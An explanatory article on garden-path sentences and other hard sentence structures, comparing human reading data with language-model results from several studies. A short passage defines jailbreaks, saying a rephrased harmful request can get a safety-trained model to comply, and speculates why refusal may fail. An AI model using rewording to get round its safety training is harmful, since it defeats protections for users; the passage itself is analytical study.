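# Garden-path sentences and adversarial phrasing: how wording misleads language models

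## What is a garden-path sentence, and in what sense does a language model parse it?

A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose beginning suggests an interpretation that later words rule out. The name comes from the idiom "to lead someone up the garden path", meaning to deceive them. Psychologists have used such sentences since the 1970s to study how people work out a sentence's structure as they read it. More recently, researchers have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the same sentences and found that the models often give the answer that fits the wrong interpretation.

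Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a plainly worded request sometimes complies when someone rephrases it. People tend to say that the wording "confused" the model, both here and with garden-path sentences. Whether the two cases have much in common is an open question, and it is hard to pose without a few terms from linguistics and a rough picture of how a language model processes a sentence.

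### The deer sentence, word by word

A parse is an analysis of which words in a sentence belong together and what role each plays. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, illustrate how a parse goes wrong with this sentence:

While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.

"While" opens a subordinate clause, so a main clause has to follow. "The man" is the subject of the subordinate clause and "hunted" is its verb. The verb "hunt" can be used with an object (the man hunted pheasants) or without one (the man hunted all day). The next words, "the deer", make a plausible object, and most readers take them as one. They now have a complete clause, "while the man hunted the deer", and expect a new subject, as in "his dog slept".

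Readers then reach "ran", which needs a subject, but they have already taken the only nearby noun phrase, "the deer", as the object of "hunted". "Ran" is therefore the disambiguating word, the one that rules out the first parse. In the correct parse, the subordinate clause ends after "hunted", which has no object, and "the deer" is the subject of "ran". The sentence leaves open what the man was hunting, which may or may not have been the deer.

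Reanalysis means giving up the first parse and building the correct one. Here the reader has to make "the deer" the subject of "ran" and reinterpret "hunted" as a verb without an object. A reader who does only the first would believe both that the deer ran and that the man was hunting it.

A comma after "hunted" would have prevented the error by ending the clause before "the deer." Reversing the clauses would also have prevented it, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."

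The ambiguity in the deer sentence is temporary, because a later word in the sentence resolves it. A lasting ambiguity remains after the sentence ends, and only context can resolve it. In "John said Mary left yesterday", "yesterday" could be when Mary left or when John spoke. Readers tend to assume it is when Mary left, but nothing later in the sentence confirms or rules out that reading.

### What human readers do

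The most famous garden-path sentence is "The horse raced past the barn fell", which the psycholinguist Thomas Bever published in a 1970 paper, "The Cognitive Basis of Linguistic Structures". Readers take "raced" as the main verb and then can't fit "fell" into the sentence. The intended meaning is "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell." A field of research on sentence processing grew partly out of that example. The essays in *Language Down the Garden Path* review more than forty years of the debates that followed.

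Researchers debated how common such errors are, since people consciously stumble over few sentences. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, argued that readers commit to a single parse all the time, and that picking the wrong one causes many small delays in reading that they don't notice. They proposed that readers follow a few simple preferences. The one that matters for the deer sentence is late closure, which means that when the grammar allows it, readers attach each new word to the clause or phrase already under construction.

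To test this they recorded the eye movements of sixteen students. Some of the sentences came in pairs like these:

- Since Jay always jogs a mile this seems like a short distance to him.
- Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance to him.

Late closure makes "a mile" the object of "jogs", which is right in the version with "this" and wrong in the other. Frazier and Rayner left out all commas to see what readers do without punctuation. Readers took 62.5 milliseconds per letter on sentences that went against the preference and 52.5 on the counterparts that followed it. The delay was concentrated at the disambiguating words. When the ambiguous phrase was long ("a mile and a half"), the average fixation (the pause between two eye movements) rose from 236 milliseconds just before those words to 301 when readers first reached them.

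The location of the delay makes the experiment persuasive. If readers built both parses at once, they should have slowed down on the ambiguous phrase itself, and they did not. If readers postponed the decision, they should have found both versions equally hard. Frazier and Rayner acknowledge that a more elaborate version of either theory could explain why one version is harder, but neither theory predicts which one.

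When readers' eyes jumped back, about half the jumps landed in the ambiguous phrase. Readers did not retrace the sentence word by word, which suggests that they usually had some idea of where the mistake was. Frazier and Rayner use this to explain why Bever's horse sentence is so much harder than most. In the deer sentence, "ran" lacks a subject, and a suitable one is right next to it. In the horse sentence, everything before "fell" already forms a sensible sentence, with no spare noun phrase to be the subject of "fell", so the reader looks for the mistake in the wrong place.

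Some theories reject late closure as the cause and propose instead that readers weigh several clues at once, including how often a verb takes an object. These theories also predict the error at "the deer". How often the verb takes an object would be a poor explanation by itself, because Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, estimated from Wikipedia that "hunt" does so in only about 40% of its uses. But a noun phrase directly after the verb, with no comma between them, is a much stronger clue than the verb alone. Language models can also use this kind of statistical clue, since they learn almost entirely from statistical patterns.

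Christianson and colleagues showed that whether readers appear to recover the correct meaning of a garden-path sentence depends on which questions they are asked. Frazier and Rayner's participants had answered occasional questions about the sentences almost always correctly, which suggested that readers recover fully. Christianson and colleagues used sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor", and asked some participants whether the steak fell to the floor and others whether Harry chewed the steak. About 12% of answers to the first question were wrong, compared with 62% of answers to the second, where the expected answer was "no". Readers had made "the steak" the subject of "fell" but often still treated it as the object of "chewed".

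A "yes" answer does not prove a misparse, because Harry is chewing, the sentence mentions a steak, and it is reasonable to suppose that he is chewing the steak. When the experimenters put the main clause first, which removes the garden path, 49% of answers were still "yes". Only the difference between the two figures can be due to the misparse.

The last two experiments addressed this objection by using verbs such as "dress" and "bathe", which without an object describe something people do to themselves. In "While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up on the ...", Anna dressed herself, so a reader who has fully reanalysed the sentence has no grounds for inferring that she dressed the baby. Yet 57% of answers said that she did. Adding a comma after "dressed" lowered the figure to 11.5%. For verbs like "hunt", the comma lowered it from 72% to 42%, and for both kinds of verb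 together, from 64.6% to 26.6%.

| Sentences in the comma experiment | Wrong "yes" without comma | Wrong "yes" with comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs like "dress" | 57.3% | 11.5% |
| Verbs like "hunt" | 71.9% | 41.7% |
| Both together | 64.6% | 26.6% |

These rates are high partly because every sentence in that experiment had a long ambiguous phrase, and readers are slower to give up a wrong parse the longer they have held it. When participants read the short sentence "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" at their own pace, the rate was 29%, compared with 11% for a version that gave "hunted" another object ("hunted the pheasant"). The groups were also small, with sixteen students in the comma experiment. Still, the effect appeared in all five experiments, and participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they were probably not guessing.

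Researchers are less certain why the wrong reading lingers. Christianson and colleagues proposed that readers stop reanalysing once the result is "good enough", leaving the subordinate clause unrepaired. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues followed this up with two eye-tracking experiments in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (2013), and attributed the lingering to competition between the two structures.

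### How a language model reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words such as "deer" are usually a single token, while rarer words are split into several. During its main phase of training, the model learns to estimate P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token wₜ given all the tokens before it. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

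Inside the model, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the model updates through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets a token's state draw on the states of other tokens. In nearly all models that generate text this attention is causal: a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. (Some older models, such as BERT, let information flow in both directions.)

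Because attention is causal, the model computes its states at "hunted" and "deer" only from the words up to that point, and "ran" does not change them. If those states represent the deer as the object of "hunted", they will continue to do so. Any correction has to happen in the states at "ran" and the tokens after it. Those later states can draw on everything before them, much as a reader can look back, but the model cannot reread "the deer" knowing what follows. A reasoning model, which generates text before it answers, can get around this by writing the sentence out again, because the states in the new copy can draw on the whole original.

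Amouyal and colleagues find it perhaps surprising that models make the same error as humans, since a model receives the complete sentence and the question together. Causal attention makes this less surprising, because the model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, even when the full text is in the prompt. The error is still not inevitable, because the states at the question's tokens come after the whole sentence and can draw on all of it.

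### What counts as evidence of a model's parse

Some older language software contained a parser, a component that produced an explicit diagram of each sentence. A language model has no such component, so there is no diagram of the deer sentence to inspect. When researchers say that a model "parses" a sentence in a certain way, they are inferring this from something else they can measure.

The probabilities the model assigns to continuations are one such measure. After "While the man hunted the deer", a model that treats "the deer" as an object should assign a high probability to a comma or a new subject, and a low probability (high surprisal) to "ran". A low probability for "ran" is weak evidence alone, since the word might be unlikely for reasons unrelated to grammar. Researchers therefore compare the surprisal of "ran" with and without a comma after "hunted".

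A model's answers to questions are evidence of how it interpreted the complete sentence. Amouyal and colleagues asked models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and recorded the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. They count "no" as correct, though they admit that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily". A "yes" may therefore reflect the same reasonable guess that people make. Verbs like "dress" give a cleaner test for models for the same reason as for people.

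They also had models split each sentence into two. "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." is correct, while putting the deer in the same sentence as "hunted" shows the misparse. If questions and paraphrases both reveal the same parse, their results should agree. The researchers measured how well the probability of a correct answer separated the sentences a model paraphrased correctly from those it got wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models averaged about 0.70 and ranged from 0.60 to 0.77. This seems closer to moderate prediction than to the strong prediction the researchers call it, and it suggests that neither task measures the parse alone.

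Researchers can study parsing more directly by training a small classifier to detect from the model's internal states whether "the deer" is treated as an object. However, the classifier may pick up information that the model never uses. To guard against this, researchers can use activation patching, in which they replace some of the states with states from another sentence and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

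### Misreading, answering from a pattern, and failing to refuse

"Confusing a model" can refer to three different failures.

A model misreads a sentence when it arrives at the wrong parse and acts on it. The standard sign is a "yes" to "Did Anna dress the baby?" after the sentence "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." A comma after "dressed" should make this error less common.

A model that answers from a pattern may not have settled on any parse, right or wrong. It responds to the grammatical shape of the input because that shape went with a certain kind of answer in training. Suppose questions like "Who wrote the novel?" were almost always answered with an author's name in the training data. A model that relied on the shape might then answer "Who wrote the cheque?" with an author's name, even if the prompt included a story about a woman buying a car. Adding punctuation would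 not help, because the question has only one sensible parse.

The remaining failure concerns safety training. A refusal is when a model declines to carry out a request, usually because of this training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are a type of adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately built or altered to make a model go wrong. Garden-path sentences need not be adversarial, since people can write them by accident, for example by leaving out a comma.

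Failing to refuse a reworded request seems close to the opposite of misreading it, because a model that gives a relevant and usable answer must have understood the request at least well enough to act on it. If the model can also restate the request correctly in plain words when asked, yet still complies, a wrong parse is a poor explanation for the failure. Misreading could still be involved if the processes that lead a model to refuse depend more heavily on the form of a request than the processes that compose its answer. The model might then, in effect, read the request correctly when composing an answer but misread it when determining whether to refuse. Answers alone cannot settle whether that happens, because they show only the combined outcome of both kinds of process.

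## Which sentence structures mislead language models, and how often?

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 language models on seven kinds of difficult sentence, one of which includes the deer sentence. Four are garden paths. In the other three, no later word rules out a parse, but the reader has to keep track of several nouns, clauses or negations at once. The researchers paired each difficult sentence with a closely matched baseline that lacked the difficulty, and asked a comprehension question about each.

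### The four garden paths

The deer sentence is a subject/object garden path, which linguists also call NP/Z because the verb seems to have a noun phrase (NP) as its object but has no object ("zero"). The baseline puts the main clause first. For both versions, the expected answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "no".

The NP/S garden path starts with a verb that can take either a noun phrase or a whole sentence (S):

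The president declared war was not an option.

In "The president declared war was not an option", a reader who stops at "war" thinks the president started a war. But "was" needs a subject, and only "war" can be it, so the president ruled war out, nearly the opposite of the first reading. The baseline version adds "that" after "declared". Some of the other items are less clear-cut. After "The policeman saw the lights were off", the expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is "no", which a careful reader could dispute.

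In the NP/VP garden path, a word that looks like a noun is really the verb, the start of a verb phrase (VP):

The old record the race.

Readers take "the old record" as a noun phrase and then have no verb to connect it to "the race". In the correct parse, "the old" means old people and "record" is the verb. The main example is "The complex houses married soldiers", in which a housing complex provides homes for soldiers who are married. It is an odd choice because the grammar also allows a parse in which complicated houses marry soldiers, and only common sense rules it out. The baseline changes "houses" to "housed", which cannot be a plural noun.

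The reduced relative is the type to which Bever's horse sentence belongs:

The chef hired last month worked overtime.

In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", "hired" at first looks like the main verb, so the chef seems to have hired someone. But the subject of "worked" has to be "the chef", so the correct reading is that someone hired the chef last month. The ambiguity arises because "hired" is both the past tense and the participle of "hire". "The chef chosen last month worked overtime" avoids this ambiguity, since "chosen" can only be a participle. The baseline spells out the relative clause ("which was hired last month"), and the question is whether the chef hired someone.

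### Three structures that are hard for other reasons

A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause instead of at its end. Double centre-embedding does this twice:

The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat.

Read from the inside out, the sentence means that the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat. The reader meets three nouns before the first verb, then must match three verbs to them in reverse order. Readers lose track of who did what and may conclude that the student liked the man, though no particular wrong reading is especially tempting. The baseline describes the same events but keeps each verb close to its subject: "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat." The question is whom the student liked.

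Depth-charge sentences stack negations:

No head injury is too trivial to be ignored.

Most people take this as advice to treat every head injury. The psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich, who described the effect in "A Verbal Illusion" (1979), compared it with "No missile is too small to be banned", which means that all missiles should be banned, however small. By the same pattern, the original sentence means that all head injuries should be ignored, however trivial. Fewer than a tenth of Wason and Reich's participants understood it that way. "No" is a negation, "too trivial to" implies another, and "ignore" means not paying attention, so readers easily lose track of the negatives and settle for whatever meaning makes sense. The name "depth charge" comes from the delay, since the misreading seems to go off only after the words have passed.

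The baseline sentence, "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", is equally bad advice but has no stacked negations. The expected answer to the question "Can you ignore head injuries?" is "yes".

Similarity-based interference arises when two nouns in a sentence are easy to mix up:

The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain.

The banker climbed the mountain. But when readers reach "climbed" and look for its subject, they have two people with occupations in memory, and the barber is closer to the verb. The baseline replaces "the barber" with "you", which is harder to confuse with a banker. The question is whether the barber (or "you") climbed the mountain, and the expected answer is "no".

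### What people and models scored

Amouyal and colleagues recruited native English speakers online and showed each person one test sentence, followed by one question. Giving each person a single item kept them from getting used to the structure or tiring of it. Ten people answered each question, for a total of 5,380 answers. For the subject/object type, the researchers reused sentences and human answers from their earlier study of garden paths.

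The models were OpenAI's GPT and o-series models and the open models Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and small versions of DeepSeek R1. Each model received eight versions of the prompt, which included a few example questions with answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the difficult sentences. GPT-5 and o3 are reasoning models, which generate "thinking" text before they answer. OpenAI does not let users turn this off, so their scores are for low reasoning effort. Qwen's thinking was switched off.

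| Structure | People | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 90B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object | 13.3 | 32 | 49 | 40 | 25 | 12 |
| NP/S | 29.7 | 45 | 56 | 57 | 29 | 10 |
| NP/VP | 18.5 | 45 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 22 |
| Reduced relative | 41.7 | 65 | 95 | 76 | 39 | 34 |
| Average, garden paths | 25.8 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 33.3 | 19.5 |
| Double centre-embedding | 32.3 | 98 | 98 | 90 | 88 | 79 |
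| Depth charge | 28.0 | 83 | 64 | 63 | 43 | 79 |
| Interference | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 91 |
| Average, other three | 32.4 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 83.0 |

GPT-5 was right about twice as often on the other structures as on garden paths. People found the two groups about equally hard.

The human scores are low partly because of how the experiment worked. People saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and couldn't look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The models received the whole sentence together with the question. People scored below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no question, even on the sentence about the banker and the barber, which few people would misread on paper. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether models read better than people do under ordinary conditions.

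Accuracy also did not rise steadily with model size. The instruction-tuned Llama 11B (a version trained to follow requests) scored 65.7% on garden paths, well above the 90B model and above GPT-5 at low effort. It probably did not parse them better, since a model that leans towards answering "no" would produce much the same pattern of scores. In the published examples, the expected answer is "no" for every garden-path question but "yes" for the depth-charge question, and this model scored only 33% on depth-charge sentences and 34% on their baselines.

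### How much of the difficulty comes from the structure

A low score on a garden path is evidence of a misparse only if the model does better on the baseline. The next table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell from the baseline sentences to the difficult ones, calculated from the accuracies that Amouyal and colleagues published. A negative number means that the model did better on the difficult sentences.

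| Structure | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 90B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object | −5 | −12 | −13 | −5 | 0 |
| NP/S | 8 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| NP/VP | 35 | 23 | 25 | 17 | 20 |
| Reduced relative | 33 | 5 | 22 | 48 | 45 |
| Average, garden paths | 18 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Double centre-embedding | −3 | −3 | −2 | −8 | 9 |
| Depth charge | 11 | 36 | 36 | 19 | 7 |
| Interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
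| Average, other three | 3 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

With the baseline subtracted, garden paths are still the harder group for GPT-5, Llama 90B and Qwen 14B, but by about 15 points, far less than the gap in raw scores. For o3 and GPT-4.1, the two groups lower scores by about the same amount, because depth-charge sentences lower both models' scores by 36 points. Whether garden paths are especially hard for models therefore depends on the model and on whether one subtracts the baseline.

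The subject/object row is the strangest because GPT-5 gave the expected "no" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" only 27% of the time even when the clauses were reversed, which removes the garden path. Its 32% on the garden-path version is therefore unlikely to reflect misparsing. People did only slightly better on the reversed version (19.1%) than on the garden-path version (13.3%).

Some models do show the effect. The smaller o3-mini scored 63% on the baseline and 18% on the garden path. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, instead compared each garden-path sentence with the same sentence with a comma after the verb. Models answered "yes" much more often without the comma, and the difference grew when the ambiguous phrase was longer, as it does in people.

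The reduced relative and NP/VP types give much better evidence. Dropping "which was" from the sentence lowered GPT-5's accuracy about the chef from 98% to 65%.

GPT-4.1 gave the literal answer to the depth-charge sentence 63% of the time, compared with 99% when the sentence had no stacked negations. Something about the negations must cause the difference, rather than a reluctance to give the bad advice that head injuries can be ignored. The comparison doesn't show whether the model loses count of the negations or assumes that the writer made a mistake. The second would be sensible, since nobody who writes this sentence means what it literally says.

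Amouyal and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in which a model, like people, does worse on the difficult version than on the baseline. Weaker models do badly on both versions, and stronger ones do well on both. How strong a model has to be depends on the structure. For interference, Qwen's 4B and 8B models were in the sweet spot, and its 14B and 32B models were past it. The pattern holds well for six of the structures but poorly for subject/object, which the researchers attribute to how little people's performance differs between the two versions.

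They also ranked the seven structures by difficulty for each model and compared each ranking with the human one. Among the open models, larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human ranking. The closest match overall was o4-mini's, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be an identical order). With only seven structures, a couple of swapped places changes the correlation a lot.

### What thinking changed

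The researchers measured the effect of thinking by switching it on in the open models and raising the effort from low to high in OpenAI's models. The numbers below are changes in percentage points.

| Structure | GPT-5 | o3 | Qwen 32B | Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object | +55 | +21 | 0 | −35 |
| NP/S | +47 | +16 | +44 | −28 |
| NP/VP | +36 | +12 | +5 | −51 |
| Reduced relative | +29 | +2 | +25 | −34 |
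| Double centre-embedding | 0 | 0 | +19 | −27 |
| Depth charge | −1 | +8 | +19 | +41 |
| Interference | −1 | −1 | +13 | −46 |

Adding the gains to GPT-5's low-effort scores puts it at about 88% on garden paths and 93% on the other structures, so most of the gap disappears. The headline figure of 46.8% is for GPT-5 at low effort, and anyone who quotes it should mention that.

These gains fit the earlier point about causal attention, since a model that repeats a sentence can process the ambiguous words with the rest of the sentence already available. But better parsing alone can't explain GPT-5's 55-point gain, because at low effort it did poorly on the deer question even without a garden path. With more thinking, it probably also relied more strictly on what the sentence states rather than what a reader would naturally assume.

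Small models mostly got worse with thinking on. Qwen 0.6B lost points on six of the seven structures, and Amouyal and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only once a model is large enough. The exception was depth charge, where Qwen 0.6B scored about 92%, compared with about 1% on subject/object and 6% on interference. The expected answer is "yes" for depth charge and "no" for the other two, so the model seems to have answered "yes" to nearly everything. It did not necessarily misparse the sentences it got wrong.

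The pattern in other small models is less consistent. The 7B DeepSeek model lost 17 to 30 points on each type of garden-path sentence and gained 61 on double centre-embedding. The researchers ran each model only once with thinking on, because of the cost, and each structure has only 24 to 45 difficult sentences, so a change of two or three points means very little.

### Is it a matter of memory?

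A model can handle double centre-embedding and still misread a garden-path sentence. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that this is because the two structures make different demands. In their account, centre-embedding and interference load working memory, the capacity to hold items in mind while using them, and depth-charge sentences also require some logical reasoning. Models have more working memory than people, so these sentences trouble them less. A garden path puts little load on memory but requires the reader to discard an interpretation, which a larger memory doesn't help with.

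The researchers say that they have not tested this conjecture, and their own results only partly fit it. It fits the results for GPT-5 at low effort fairly well. It is less able to explain why depth-charge sentences reduced the performance of o3 and GPT-4.1 more than any of the garden paths did, unless the models' difficulty is with the logical reasoning.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) is more sceptical of the comparison with human memory. People's trouble with centre-embedding grows with each added clause and eases when the innermost noun is a pronoun. Both facts make sense if people know the grammar but run out of memory while applying it. According to the paper, current models have no comparable distinction between knowing the grammar and having the resources to use it, and there is no reason to think that more time or memory would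 change how they handle such sentences. If so, calling a model's memory "larger" than a person's does not explain much. Researchers can test the claim about time by nesting the clauses deeper and letting the models reason before they answer.

### Deeper nesting

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduced CenterBench, a set of 360 centre-embedded sentences with 9,720 questions. Each sentence has one to six embedded clauses. Half of the sentences describe plausible events, such as a truck hitting a car. The other half give each noun the typical actions of another, so that a bat trumpets and an elephant sprays like a skunk.

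They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then the thinking version of each (for DeepSeek, the separate model R1). Without thinking, accuracy fell steadily from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6.

Plausibility made little difference at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 the models did better on the plausible sentences, and by level 6 the average difference was more than nine points. It was far larger on simple questions about who did what. Claude's scores on those were:

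| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, no thinking | 99.2 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 80.9 |
| Implausible, no thinking | 95.4 | 81.8 | 53.0 | 43.0 |
| Plausible, thinking | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 94.6 |
| Implausible, thinking | 99.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 91.9 |

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models stop analysing the structure as it gets deeper and rely instead on which things usually go together. Associations such as what spiders do to flies can be enough to answer many questions about a sentence the model has not parsed. The implausible sentences may also be harder because many of their verbs come with a preposition, and a run of words like "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared" is difficult to divide into verbs. The researchers accept that their plausible and implausible sentences differ in how often words occur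 together as well as in how plausible the events are, and argue that the two cannot be separated.

On simple questions, thinking nearly closed the gap for Claude. This counts against the idea that extra time should make no difference, at least for reasoning models, which can write down each noun-verb pair as they work it out.

Thinking did not always help. When asked how many entities a sentence mentioned, Claude and DeepSeek sometimes reached the right number and then changed it to a wrong one. In another case, the correct parse had a teacher reading a mailman his rights. Gemini rejected this and answered that nobody in the sentence did so. Claude reached the correct answer in 601 tokens and DeepSeek in 3,498.

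The scores on CenterBench's hardest questions need more caution. These are about what series of events led to an action, or what resulted from someone's involvement. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer is that the dog barked because the mailman startled it, which the sentence implies but does not state. Claude without thinking got only about half of these questions right at level 1, even though it made almost no mistakes there about who did what. The low scores at level 6 (18% on plausible sentences, 59% with thinking) therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the nesting.

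Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a pilot with 24 people, three for each of eight sentences. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at levels 1 to 4. Each level had only one plausible sentence, so accuracy may have risen at level 4 just because that sentence was easy.

Daniel Hardt reached a more favourable conclusion about models in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025). According to Amouyal and colleagues, Hardt found that models handle centre-embedded sentences almost perfectly when the prompt contains examples. Madhusudan and colleagues add that GPT-4 stayed accurate up to three or four levels of embedding when asked which noun went with which verb, but they object that Hardt did not control for plausibility.

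The studies mostly agree that models can handle double centre-embedding. GPT-5 and o3 scored 98% on it without any examples, and Claude answered more than 80% of simple questions correctly at the same depth. The studies disagree mainly about deeper nesting, where they differ in models, questions and prompts. Examples could well matter, since they show a model which noun to pair with which verb.

For that reason, Amouyal and colleagues meant to keep all seven structures out of their example questions. But one of their prompts included "The doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday", which has the same form as the sentence about the banker and the barber. This example may have slightly raised the models' high scores on interference.

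### Newer models

The seven-structure study, *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2026), appeared at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026, and its abstract gives the same figures for GPT-5. Newer models had overtaken GPT-5 by then. The study also included no closed models from Anthropic or Google. CenterBench did, but it covers only centre-embedding and used models from 2025.

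No published study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on these seven structures. The most recent garden-path study, by Ding in October 2026, used 24 open models with at most 70 billion parameters because the experiments required access to the models' internal states. GPT-5 improved with more thinking, which suggests that current reasoning models would do well on most of these sentences when they have time to think, but how well they do when they answer quickly is unknown.

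## Why do models misread garden-path sentences, and do the tests measure misreading?

GPT-5 usually answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" even when the sentence contained no garden path, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the model misread the sentence. The deer sentences come from *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, in which Amouyal and colleagues studied what makes garden-path sentences hard for people and whether the same things make them hard for models. Their results also help show how much of the error comes from misreading.

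### Three explanations

The researchers considered three explanations, which could all be partly true.

One is that reanalysis is hard, and readers never fully undo the first parse. If so, reversing the clauses should help, because it leaves them nothing to undo:

The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted.

Another is that the noun is a plausible object. Men hunt deer, so a reader may conclude that this man hunted this deer, wherever the two appear in the sentence. Swapping the deer for something people don't hunt should then help:

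While the man hunted the child ran into the woods.

Or the verb may call for an object. Hunting is always hunting for something, and when the sentence leaves that out, the reader may fill the gap with the nearest noun. Verbs such as "wash" and "dress", which linguists call reflexive, leave no such gap. The study grouped them with verbs such as "grow" and "roll", whose subject undergoes the change when there is no object. Sentences with either kind of verb should be easier:

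While the boy washed the dog barked loudly.

This last comparison is looser than the others, because it replaces the whole sentence instead of changing one thing in it.

Amouyal and colleagues used 45 sentences with verbs like "hunt" and 24 with verbs like "wash" or "grow". Each "hunt" sentence had four versions, with either a plausible or an implausible noun and either a garden path or reversed clauses. Each of the other sentences had two versions. About half of the sentences came from Christianson and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 rated the plausibility of each event from 1 to 7, and the researchers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least three points. Every sentence had a simple question ("Did the deer run into the woods?") and a garden-path question ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). Ten people answered each of the 456 combinations of sentence and question, under the same time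 limits as in the later study of seven structures.

### What people answered

People got 95.4% of the simple questions right and 37.0% of the garden-path questions. Their high score on the simple questions suggests that they read the sentences and had enough time to answer, so inattention probably explains few of their errors on the garden-path questions.

The table shows how often people gave the expected answer, "no", to the garden-path question. For models, it shows the average probability of that answer, as a percentage. "Tuned" means instruction-tuned.

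| Sentence type | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 27B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hunted the deer", garden path | 13.3 | 8.7 | 17.2 | 68.0 | 57.0 | 6.0 |
| Same, clauses reversed | 19.8 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 43.6 | 57.0 | 16.7 |
| "Hunted the child", garden path | 48.0 | 62.0 | 79.2 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 42.1 |
| Same, clauses reversed | 56.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
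| "Washed the dog", garden path | 30.4 | 22.3 | 38.4 | 91.7 | 71.2 | 12.3 |
| Same, clauses reversed | 63.7 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 99.2 | 91.3 | 90.1 |

All three changes raised people's scores on average: an implausible noun by 35 points, a verb like "wash" by 31 and reversing the clauses by 16. The researchers conclude that the plausibility of the noun mattered most.

The averages combine sentence types with very different results. Reversing the clauses improved people's scores by 33 points on the "wash" sentences, but by only 8 on the child sentences and 7 on the deer sentences, where the gain could be chance (p = 0.065). Removing the garden path can't help much when readers would answer "yes" about the deer anyway.

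The explanation based on the verb also predicts that verbs that seldom take an object will mislead readers less than verbs that usually do. This prediction failed. In the study's Wikipedia counts, the share of uses with an object ranged from about 10% for "sail" to 78% for "explore", but the correlation between this share and accuracy was never above 0.19.

The 37.0% also depends on how the experiment was set up. In a 2006 experiment by Christianson and colleagues, people scored 43% on reversed sentences like the deer one, and nearly 90% on reversed sentences with reflexive verbs. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that the earlier participants got used to the task because they each saw many sentences.

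### Whether models follow the same order

The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78% across all six sentence types, and the untuned Gemma 2 27B came next with 74%. Asking models to reason step by step made no significant difference, whereas GPT-5 later made large gains from thinking.

These averages are a poor measure of how well a model parses. The researchers also tested early versions of a model called OLMo, saved during its training. The earliest 7B version, trained on only 8 billion tokens, scored between 65% and 67% on every sentence type, beating GPT-4's average of about 44%. Its scores varied so little because it leaned towards answering "no" whatever the sentence. The same leaning may have raised the untuned Gemma's average, since the tuned version averaged only about 40%.

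Changes in a model's score from one sentence type to another are more informative. These are the average gains in percentage points, calculated from the scores above:

| Change to the sentence | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 27B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible noun | 35 | 60 | 67 | 34 | 31 | 51 |
| Verb like "wash" | 31 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
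| Clauses reversed | 16 | 29 | 10 | −5 | 9 | 43 |

GPT-4, GPT-4o and the untuned Gemma showed the same order as humans. For o1-preview, the verb mattered slightly more than the noun, and for the tuned Gemma, reversing the clauses mattered slightly more than the verb. So the noun's plausibility is usually the strongest influence on models too, but the rest of the order varies.

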